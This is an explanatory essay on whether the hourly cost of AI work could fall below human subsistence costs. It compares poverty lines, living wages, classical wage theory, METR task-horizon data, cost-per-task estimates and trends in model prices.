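# When AI labor costs less than human subsistence: prices, wages and bargaining power

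## Four thresholds, and what it costs to keep a person alive

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer customers, translate documents and draft reports, work that employers could once buy only from people. The companies that run these systems charge for that work, just as people work for a wage. But a worker needs food, shelter and enough health to keep working, and these cost money whatever the employer thinks the work is worth. Economists call the minimum a person needs to cover them the cost of subsistence. The question is what would happen to wages, jobs and workers' bargaining power if a machine could do an hour of human work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

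People who argue about this often run together four claims, each of which describes a different threshold:

1. AI does a kind of work for less than the going wage.
2. AI does it for less than the worker's subsistence cost.
3. The market wage for human work falls below subsistence cost.
4. People's total income, from every source, falls below subsistence cost.

A bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and needs $8 an hour to live on. An AI system that does an hour's bookkeeping for $15 undercuts her wage, but it still costs more than her subsistence, so she could keep the job by accepting $14. If the system's cost drops to $2, she can no longer compete on price at any wage she could live on. Her pay may still stay well above $8, because she might move to a job that AI does badly, such as caring for old people at $18 an hour, or the law might require a human signature on the accounts. If AI can later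 do the care work well too, and her best remaining offer is $5, she faces a sub-subsistence wage, meaning a market wage that does not cover the worker's own upkeep. Whether she goes hungry then depends on her other income and assets, such as a pension, a husband's earnings, a house, shares or a state benefit.

Eighteenth-century China is an example of very low wages without starvation. Allen, Bassino and colleagues (2011) compared workers' earnings across Europe and Asia with the cost of bare subsistence. A man who worked all year as a farm labourer in the Yangzi Delta earned about 12 taels of silver, which covered 53 percent of the 22.59 taels his family needed for subsistence. His wife could earn another 14.61 taels by spinning and weaving cotton for 200 days, which brought the household's income to 18 percent above subsistence. A single man needed only a third of the family's budget, about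 7.5 taels, so he could live on a farm labourer's wage.

The four thresholds do not have to be crossed in order. The Yangzi labourer's wage fell short of his family's needs even though he had no machine to compete against. A person who finds no work can be destitute even while the going wage stays high.

### Terms for comparing a machine with a worker

Developers pay up front to train an AI model, which takes a long computation. Running the finished model is called inference, and every use costs money for chips and electricity. Companies usually charge for inference by the token, a unit of text of roughly three-quarters of a word, so a 300-word page is about 400 tokens.

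AI use is often priced by the token and human labor by the hour, so comparing their costs requires a common unit. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of AI work that would take a competent person one hour, however long the AI takes. If a bookkeeper needs an hour to reconcile a month of bank statements and an AI system does it in two minutes, the system has done one human-equivalent hour of work. The hourly AI cost is the full cost of getting that much work done to an acceptable standard, including failed attempts and the time spent checking the result. A kind of work reaches its subsistence crossover when its hourly AI cost falls below the subsistence cost.

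On the human side, the central idea is the marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. Say a tenth picker adds $90 a day to an orchard's harvest. Competition pushes her pay toward $90, because an owner who pays her $60 will lose her to a neighbour who offers $80, and an owner who pays her $100 loses money on her. If she added only $2 a day, her pay in a competitive market would be $2, however much she needed to live on.

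### Five ways to measure subsistence

A person has living costs for all 8,760 hours of the year, but a full-time worker works only about 2,000 of them. Each hour of work therefore has to cover the cost of about 4.4 hours of living. The cost per hour worked is the daily cost multiplied by 365 and divided by 2,000.

The lowest measure counts only food energy. A working adult needs about 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, an average of 97 to 121 watts, or about as much as an incandescent light bulb uses. Our World in Data's *Daily cost of a calorie sufficient diet* (2025) defines the cheapest such diet as 2,330 kilocalories of whichever starchy staple costs least locally. Our World in Data reported an average price across countries of $0.83 a day, or $0.15 per hour worked.

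Calories alone are a poor definition of survival. In *Absolute Poverty* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen used a computer to find the cheapest diets that meet given nutritional requirements in 20 countries. When he required only 1,700 kilocalories a day, the cheapest diet was always a single food, which was a grain or flour in twelve countries and vegetable oil, about a cup a day, in the other eight. A population fed on oil alone would die. Adding requirements for protein and fat gave more plausible diets of grain, a little oil and sometimes beans, but these supplied almost no vitamin C, so scurvy would be widespread. The diets resembled what poor people really eat only when Allen added iron, vitamin C and several B vitamins. They then contained five foods on average and weighed 344 kilograms a year instead of 200.

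Historians work with a budget a little more generous than bare calories. Allen, Bassino and colleagues drew one up for southern China that gives each person, per year, 171 kilograms of rice, 20 of beans, 3 of meat or fish and 3 of oil, plus 1.3 kilograms each of soap, candles and lamp oil, three metres of cotton cloth and a small amount of fuel. The food comes to about 1,940 kilocalories a day. They added 5 percent for rent, multiplied by three for a family and assumed 250 days of work a year. They judged that a person would have struggled to survive on less than one person's share.

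They priced this basket in grams of silver, which doesn't help in a comparison with AI. The nearest modern costing is probably Allen's budget for the calories, protein and fat diet plus minimal fuel, clothing and housing. In developing countries it averaged $1.84 a day in 2011, or $0.34 per hour worked. His fuller budget, which adds vitamins, cost about 40 percent more than the World Bank's poverty line at the time ($1.90 a day), or roughly $2.66 a day and $0.49 per hour worked.

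In the United States the fuller budget cost $3.72 a day, or $0.68 per hour worked, which is about $1 per hour after inflation since 2011. Rent accounts for much of the difference in the budget's cost between rich and poor countries. Allen allowed three square metres of housing per person, the density of a Nairobi slum, and even that cost $1.76 a day in an American city. He left out medical care and schooling.

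The best-known measure is the World Bank's international poverty line, now $3.00 per person per day. According to the Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), statisticians converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries to a common currency, took the median, which was Burkina Faso's at $3.04, and rounded it. At 2,000 hours a year, $3.00 a day is $0.55 per hour worked, or about $1.10 if the worker supports a second person. The Bank also publishes lines typical of lower-middle-income countries ($4.20) and upper-middle-income ones ($8.30), which come to $0.77 and $1.51 an hour for a worker supporting only themselves.

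About 838 million people lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2022, so survival is possible below that line. A healthy diet, one that meets national dietary guidelines at the lowest local prices, cost an average of $4.28 a day in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026). That is more than the $3.00 line even after adjusting the line for inflation since 2021, and about 2.7 billion people could not afford such a diet.

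Official poverty lines in rich countries are far higher. The 2026 US guideline is $15,960 a year for one person and $21,640 for two (Federal Register, 2026), or $7.98 and $10.82 an hour over 2,000 hours. The second person adds only about a third of the cost of the first, because two people can share a home.

The living wage, which campaigners use to argue for better pay, is higher still. MIT's *What Is the Living Wage Calculator?* describes it as the local rate a full-time worker needs to cover a family's basic needs. The Star-Telegram (2026), a Texas newspaper, reported from the calculator's data that a single adult in Texas needs $21.77 an hour and an adult with one child needs $35.77. Britain has a voluntary version, the "real living wage", which the Resolution Foundation's *Calculating the Real Living Wage for London and the rest of the UK 2026* (2026) says reflects what families need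 to get by. It rose to at least £14.10 an hour in October 2026, according to MoneySavingExpert's *Real living wage to increase to at least £14.10 an hour* (2026).

| Measure | Kind of dollar | Per person per day | Per hour worked | With a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest starchy staple (Our World in Data) | international | $0.83 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Calories, protein and fat, plus fuel, cloth and rent, developing countries (Allen) | international, 2011 | $1.84 | $0.34 | $0.67 |
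| Extreme poverty line (World Bank) | international, 2021 | $3.00 | $0.55 | $1.10 |
| Basic needs, United States (Allen) | US, 2011 | $3.72 | $0.68 | $1.36 |
| Upper-middle-income poverty line (World Bank) | international, 2021 | $8.30 | $1.51 | $3.03 |
| US poverty guideline (Federal Register) | US, 2026 | $43.73 | $7.98 | $10.82 |
| Living wage, Texas (MIT) | US, 2026 | $124.06 | $21.77 | $35.77 |

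The Texas rates assume a 2,080-hour year, MIT's convention, and the second person in that row is a child.

The highest hourly figure is more than 140 times the lowest, so a claim that AI has become "cheaper than subsistence" means little unless it specifies the threshold. The starchy staple is too low a standard, since nobody could keep working on that diet alone. The living wage is too high, since it is three times the federal minimum wage of $7.25, and people who earn the minimum survive and keep working. That leaves a range for the United States of about $1 to $8 an hour. The lower end covers only strict physical survival. It pays for a sleeping space that would often be illegal and leaves nothing for a doctor, bus fare or a phone, so a person living on it would struggle to hold most American jobs. If subsistence means staying alive and able to work, the realistic figure for a rich country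 is much closer to $8.

### Why poverty-line dollars are not the dollars that buy AI

The World Bank measures its $3.00 threshold in international dollars, which economists calculate from purchasing power parities (PPPs), exchange rates that equalize what money buys in different countries. One international dollar buys roughly as much in Burkina Faso as one US dollar buys in the United States. Because food, rent and services are cheaper in poor countries, a person there can usually reach the threshold with much less than three US dollars at the market exchange rate.

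AI companies, however, charge in market dollars, not international dollars. If prices in a poor country are a third of American prices, the $3.00 line costs $1.00 a day at the market exchange rate, and the subsistence cost per hour worked falls from $0.55 to about $0.18. An AI system that did an hour's work for $0.40 would cost less than the unconverted $0.55, but more than twice what it actually costs to keep a local worker alive. Comparing AI prices with subsistence costs in international dollars therefore makes the crossover look closer in poor countries than it is.

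The conversion is rough even when done properly, because ordinary PPPs reflect the spending of average households, and the very poor buy different things. When Allen compared countries by the cost of the same basic needs, he found that the right exchange rate in developing and middle-income countries was only half to three-quarters of the ordinary PPP. Housing is the biggest complication, since at market exchange rates the poor in rich countries pay at least ten times as much for it as the poor in poor countries. Allen argued that nobody in the United States, Britain or France could have lived on $1.90 a day, the World Bank's poverty line at the time.

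### Why economists once expected wages to settle at subsistence

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus argued that population grows faster than the food supply until hunger, disease or delayed marriage holds it back. David Ricardo built a theory of wages on this idea in *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He argued that market wages drift back to labor's "natural price", the wage at which workers can live and raise just enough children to replace themselves. In the 1860s, the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle called this the iron law of wages.

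The mechanism has two parts. The first is diminishing returns on land. More workers on the same fields produce more food in total, but each additional worker adds less than the one before. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, sets this out with a standard production function. With capital left out for simplicity, it is

Y = A × L^a × T^(1−a)

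where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, T is the amount of land and a is a number between 0 and 1. The wage equals the marginal product of labor, which works out as

w = a × A × (T / L)^(1−a).

If a is 0.6, doubling the number of workers on the same land cuts the wage by about 24 percent.

Wages also affect the size of the population. When wages are above subsistence, more children survive and the workforce grows, which pushes wages down. When wages are below it, people starve or marry later, the workforce shrinks and wages recover. Wages therefore settle at the level that keeps the population steady, and better technology raises them only temporarily. With a at 0.6, doubling A doubles pay at first, but pay returns to its old level once the population has grown to about 5.7 times its original size. According to Barnett, technology in the centuries before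 the Industrial Revolution improved too slowly to make up for the shortage of farmland, and most people stayed extremely poor.

The historical record only partly fits the theory. In the Chinese and Italian cities that Allen, Bassino and colleagues studied, unskilled labourers lived close to the barest family budget through much of the eighteenth century. But in the middle of the century, before industrial growth had raised pay much, labourers in London and Amsterdam already earned four times that budget, and those in Oxford earned between 2.5 and 3 times. Ricardo had allowed for some of this, since he thought the natural price of labour depended on custom as well as biology. Workers who regard meat and decent clothes as necessities will delay marriage rather than live without them, which keeps population in check at a higher wage.

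After the Industrial Revolution, wages rose well above subsistence in the countries that industrialized. Barnett attributes this to innovation beginning to outpace population growth. In the formula above, if population grows by 1 percent a year, technology has to improve by 0.4 percent a year to keep wages level, and any further improvement raises them. Two other changes helped. Factories, railways and machines became more important to production than farmland, and unlike farmland, they can be multiplied through investment. Families also began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so higher pay no longer led to a larger workforce that would push wages back down.

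The classical theory was grim, but it put a floor under wages. Pay could not stay below subsistence because a starving workforce shrinks, and employers then have to bid for the people who remain. The floor holds only while people are the sole source of labor. If an AI system can do the same work, employers can replace the missing workers with machines, and a smaller workforce no longer brings wages back up. Barnett, who puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 at roughly one in three, concludes that once AI could do every kind of human job, the minimum price of labor would depend on the energy needed to run the machines, not on what a person needs to eat.

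## What an hour of AI work costs

AI developers do not publish an hourly cost for AI work that could be compared with the $1 to $8 per hour worked that it costs to keep an American worker alive. Such a figure would be hard to calculate because the number of tokens needed for an hour's worth of work depends on the model, the job and how often the model fails.

### Why running time is the wrong measure

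One shortcut is to calculate the cost of running a model for an hour. The blog post *How much does an LLM charge per hour for its services?* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots) multiplies a model's price per output token by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. OpenAI's o3 came to $7.16 an hour, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to $8.67 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to $11.89. The post compares these rates with average hourly wages of $1.42 in Bangladesh, $5.03 in India and $12.93 in Germany, and with Poland's minimum wage of $7.35. It concludes that once a model's running cost drops below the local minimum wage, AI becomes the cheapest employee in every country at once.

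This calculation leaves out how much work the model gets done. Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and needs 20,000 tokens to reconcile a month of accounts. At 100 tokens a second, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour and costs $3.60 an hour. If engineers double its speed, the hourly cost rises to $7.20 and the model looks more expensive, although reconciling the accounts still costs 20 cents and takes half as long.

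The calculation also leaves out input tokens, as the post notes. These matter a lot for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. An agent typically rereads its instructions, files and earlier results at each step, and the developer charges for the rereading.

Measuring AI work in hours can also make AI look more productive than it is. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. In Fortune, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described this as agents doing three days' work for every one by the company's researchers. But *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the figure measures how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still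 counts as a full workday.

### Measuring AI work in human hours

The human-equivalent hour avoids both errors because it does not depend on how long the AI runs. The most widely used data on how long tasks take people come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt well-defined tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve to their success rate by task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, which is about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. When an agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person.

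Tasks that take people longer tend to need more computing, though with a lot of variation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found this by comparing the length of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one.

The human-equivalent hour is still an imprecise unit. METR warns that its contractors know much less about each task than a professional would in their own job, so they probably take longer. If an agent does a task for $4 that would take a contractor two hours and a professional 30 minutes, it costs $2 per human-equivalent hour measured against the contractor and $8 measured against the professional.

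Other choices raise the estimated cost. METR, for example, leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) counted their attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and got horizons 28 to 47 percent longer, which would cut the cost per hour by between a fifth and a third. An hour of two-minute jobs is also a different test from an hour of half-hour jobs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes.

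### Ord's estimate from METR's cost curves

METR's headline time horizons measure the best an agent can do, regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. He used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the horizon each model reaches against the money available per task. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR keeps adding computing power until performance stops improving, and sometimes long after that.

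If H(x) is the horizon a model reaches with a budget of x dollars per task, the hourly cost is x / H(x). The chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, so any straight line with a slope of 1 joins points with the same hourly cost, and lines further to the left are cheaper. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touched its curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Up to that point, 1 percent more money adds more than 1 percent to the horizon, and beyond it, less than 1 percent. Eventually the curve goes almost flat. Ord defined the saturation point as the place where 10 percent more money lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent, a cutoff he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

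At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). A human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. The agents became much more expensive as tasks approached the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where its performance began to plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On 1.5-hour tasks, the longest it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt.

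Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. He was cautious about the highest figures because METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an older and expensive model, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. Without o3 and GPT-5, little of the upward trend remains.

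### What completed tasks actually cost

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. The reply estimated each run's cost from its token count and the model's market price, then divided that by the human cost of the same task in METR's data. On tasks that a model completed and that were close to its time horizon, AI cost about 3 percent as much as a person. That share did not trend upward across model generations. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer, 3 percent is $3.60 an hour.

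The two estimates differ so much because the budget on METR's chart is a limit, and an agent usually spends less than its limit. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on the chart it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length. METR fits the horizon to tasks of every length, so successes on long tasks raise it too, and at budgets above $10 most of the improvement came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divided the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon. According to the reply, this overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

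The reply also covers how fast AI improves for a buyer with a strict budget. When spending was capped at between a quarter and one thirty-second of the human cost, the longest task that a model had at least an even chance of completing doubled in length every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap.

The reply has better evidence on the trend because it covers more models, including newer ones, and uses the tokens that agents actually consumed. Its 3 percent figure is harder to accept as a price because it counts only successes. Agents may succeed mostly on cheap tasks, and a buyer also pays for failures. Including failed attempts raised the median cost for o3 and two other OpenAI reasoning models but hardly changed it for most of the others.

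If an agent fails half the time and each failure costs as much as a success, 3 percent becomes 6 percent, or $7.20 an hour, still just under the US poverty guideline of $7.98 per hour worked. Compared with an insider who works four times as fast as METR's contractors, the cost would be nearly $29 an hour. Neither Ord nor the reply counted the time people spend checking the results.

### The expenditure horizon

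Both estimates treat a task as either done or not done. Much real work has no such end point, since a program can always run faster and a report can always be clearer. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this kind of work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that budget and the person above it.

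METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8 percent. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every improvement, and scaled those estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on about 16 hours of work per 1 percent saved, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

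METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Each agent had 32 specialized chips for experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, far more than inference. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent, for a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, for a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50 to 60 percent of these gains came from changes worth keeping.

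The agents made most of their gains quickly and found little after that. A gain of 1.5 percent is worth about 24 hours of human work. An agent that spent the full $10,000 to get it would cost more than $400 per human-equivalent hour, nearly three times the human rate. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who take the fruit within reach and can reach no higher when sent out again.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1 percent gain costs a person $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

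The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* listed Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among the newer models that METR's test also left out. The AI company Prime Intellect has since run these models on a related version of the contest. Across the 153 runs in its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5 closed 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 53.6 percent for Opus 5, 39.4 percent for Opus 4.8 and 8.1 percent for GPT-5.5.

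Fable 5 also kept improving for longer. It had closed about 41 percent of the gap after 24 hours and about twice that by the end of its run of almost nine days, whereas GPT-5.5 made no further progress after its first day. Prime Intellect did not compare the cost with that of human labor, so these runs don't give an expenditure horizon, but they suggest that Fable 5's would be well above $3,300.

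The expenditure horizon measures agents working alone, but most people who use AI at work share the job with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked to speed up a piece of training software. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the newer model saved about $540 of human time, not counting any difference in the models' running costs.

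Some companies already spend heavily on this kind of joint work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some OpenAI researchers each used agents costing up to $23,000 a day. At METR's rate, that would pay for 19 more researchers.

### Failures and checking

To include failures and checking, let a be the cost of one attempt, c the cost of checking it, p the chance that it succeeds and h the number of hours the task would take a person. On average it takes 1/p attempts to get one success, so

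cost per success = (a + c) / p

and dividing that by h gives the hourly AI cost.

Suppose an engineer who earns $120 an hour uses AI for a programming task that would take 90 minutes by hand. Each attempt costs $1.30, about the median for GPT-5's successes on tasks of this length, and half of the attempts succeed. The engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, which costs $30. A success then costs an average of ($1.30 + $30) / 0.5 = $62.60, of which $60 is for the engineer's time. Doing the task by hand would cost $180.

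| What the buyer counts | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| One successful attempt | $0.87 |
| Failed attempts as well | $1.73 |
| Failed attempts, plus checking by a $120-an-hour engineer | $41.73 |
| Failed attempts, plus checking at the US poverty guideline of $7.98 an hour | $4.39 |

A successful attempt costs less to run than the strictest American survival budget, which is about $1 an hour. Including failed attempts raises the cost above that budget, but it is still far below the poverty guideline. Adding an engineer's checking raises it to more than five times the guideline. The AI does the work for about a third of the engineer's pay, so it has passed the first of the four thresholds, but it is far from the second.

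That conclusion depends on what the checker earns. Each human-equivalent hour in this example includes 20 minutes of checking. If the checker earned $7.98 an hour, the total cost would drop to $4.39, well below subsistence. Few people who can judge an engineer's code would work for that wage today.

Lower success rates raise the cost quickly. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but only 25 percent of the harder programming tasks involving inference software. At the lower rate, the cost in the example doubles to about $83 an hour. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic tests.

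The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but often it is less likely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. After one failure, there is a two-in-three chance that the task is one it never solves, so a second attempt has only a one-in-six chance of working. At those odds, one success takes six checked attempts on average, which cost about $188. An engineer would charge $180, so after the first failure it is slightly cheaper to hand the job to a person.

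Long tasks are harder still. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, and a 50 percent chance of completing a five-hour task, its chance of completing a 40-hour task is 1 in 256. If an attempt costs $1 for each hour of human work it covers, the cost per successful hour is $2 on five-hour tasks, $4 on ten-hour tasks and $256 on 40-hour tasks, before the cost of any checking. Halving the price of tokens would cut the cost on 40-hour tasks to $128 per successful hour, while doubling the length of task the agent can complete half the time, from five hours to ten, would cut it to $16.

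The usual remedy is to split the job into shorter pieces and check each one. With eight five-hour pieces and a 15-minute, $30 check after every attempt, the cost falls from $256 to $14 per human-equivalent hour, of which $12 is checking. If each check takes an hour, the cost is $50 per human-equivalent hour.

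## How fast the cost of AI work falls, and when it would pass subsistence

Estimates of the hourly cost of AI go out of date within months. The cost of doing the same job to the same standard falls each year because new models reach that standard more cheaply, but buyers who always use the strongest model on sale have been paying more. The cost also depends on how many tokens a task takes, which falls as models become more concise and rises as people give them longer jobs. Forecasts of cheap AI labor usually rely on the price of a fixed level of ability, which has fallen fastest.

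### The price of a fixed level of ability

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmark tests in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, a score of 75 percent cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

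The cost of AI work falls fastest when an ability is new. Soon after a model first reached a given score, the cost of reaching that score was falling 75-fold a year, but two years later it was falling only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

An older Epoch AI estimate, using data to early 2025, put the price decline at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score a model had to reach. It compared prices per token, so it missed the extra tokens that reasoning models use to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and puts the decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

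Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, reached the same range by multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used to complete a benchmark. From data covering April 2024 to November 2025, they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They estimated that, among models with equal scores, cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

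On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the estimated fall in cost is 4.7-fold. That benchmark is the closest of the three to paid work, but the estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90 percent confidence interval includes the possibility of no fall. Including every model lowers the estimates to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond, 7.0-fold on mathematics and 1.6-fold on software.

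### Why broader price measures fall more slowly

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked prices across the whole market for text and code models, not just the cheapest ones, from January 2025 to July 2026. It combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 benchmark scores. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7 percent a year. In a regression comparing models of equal ability, prices fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

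The gap arises because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so most of the decline comes in a few months when important models enter the market. February and September 2025 account for half of the decline. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026.

Zhu also found no clear fall in the cost of a completed task, but that result is weak because it applies token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month and covers only 14 of the 87 models that mark the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from a software consultancy, used the same testing firm's measurements of cost per task and found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before.

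*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price per token, at equal ability, falls about 70 percent a year. The estimate gives more weight to models that people use more. Its data begin in February 2024, so they include a price war outside the period Zhu covers.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) dates the start of that price war to May 2024, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek began selling a model for $0.14 per million input tokens. Du sorted 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 into price bands and fitted a curve to each. The fitted price halved every 1.10 years for models under $0.50 per million input tokens and every 1.55 years for those between $0.50 and $5. Prices for flagship models, above $5, showed no clear decline.

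These half-lives correspond to yearly falls of only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold, but they do not measure the price of a given level of ability. A model that gets cheap enough drops out of its band, so prices within a band can stay level while the models in it improve. Du gives the example of OpenAI's models, whose price fell 15-fold in about two years, from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, even though GPT-4.1 was the better model. The fits are also loose, with time explaining 19 percent of the variation in the cheapest band, 31 percent in the middle one and 3 percent among flagships.

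An employer who wants to automate bookkeeping needs the cheapest model that can keep accounts, so estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls are more relevant than average model prices. But those estimates come from benchmarks, and Epoch AI points out that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on them, so the price of AI for real work probably falls more slowly than 13-fold a year.

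### Why the best models have not become cheaper to use

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running the highest-scoring model at each point in time. On their three benchmarks, that cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Prices per token generally fell, but the best models used so many more tokens that running them cost more. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the cost of the best result rises tenfold.

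Du found a similar pattern in list prices. In several quarters, reasoning models sold for roughly 20 or more times the price of other models, which kept flagship prices high. DeepSeek then released a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1, so a large part of the premium had been profit.

Both trends can hold at once, because last year's best ability becomes cheap while this year's is expensive. The best model can also get more expensive without raising the hourly cost of AI work, since a stronger model may do more human hours of work per dollar. Ord and his critic disagreed about whether stronger models do.

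### What pushes the cost down

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes of the decline by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sellers of these models compete on price and can add little markup, so the fall in their prices mostly reflects better technology. The researchers subtracted the drop in computing hardware costs, about 30 percent a year, from that fall and attributed the rest to algorithms. They attributed the difference between open-weight models and the others to competition.

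On GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold yearly fall is the product of a factor of about 1.4 from hardware, 3.2 from algorithms and 1.2 from competition. On the mathematics problems, the factor from competition is about 2.5. Competition cannot keep lowering prices indefinitely, because a seller with a 60 percent margin can cut its price 2.5-fold by giving up that margin, but only once.

Algorithms here include everything that lets a model reach the same result with less computation. Developers train small models on the output of large ones (distillation), find ways to generate each token with fewer calculations, and train models to reason in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2,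 so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI thinks the fall in the cost of AI work might slow. A model probably needs some minimum size to work as a capable agent, however well its developer trains it, and heavily distilled models tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Company bills in 2026

Businesses noticed rising AI costs in 2026. *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports, describes a small company whose AI spending rose sevenfold on the day in May when Anthropic switched it to token pricing. Uber's chief technology officer had already overrun his AI budget. Anthropic billed a four-person team at the startup Swan AI $113,000, and an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia said his team's computing cost far more than its employees.

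AI bills can rise even when an hour of AI work gets cheaper. Agents can work through the night, so total use can grow much faster than prices fall. CatalystNeuro argues in a post that people spend more on AI as it gets cheaper because they find more uses for it.

The sevenfold jump differs because the company's usage had not changed. AI developers had been subsidizing subscriptions heavily. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that a $200 monthly plan could buy $8,000 worth of Anthropic's tokens at list prices, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's. A fivefold annual fall in the price of AI work would offset a sevenfold increase in about 14 months.

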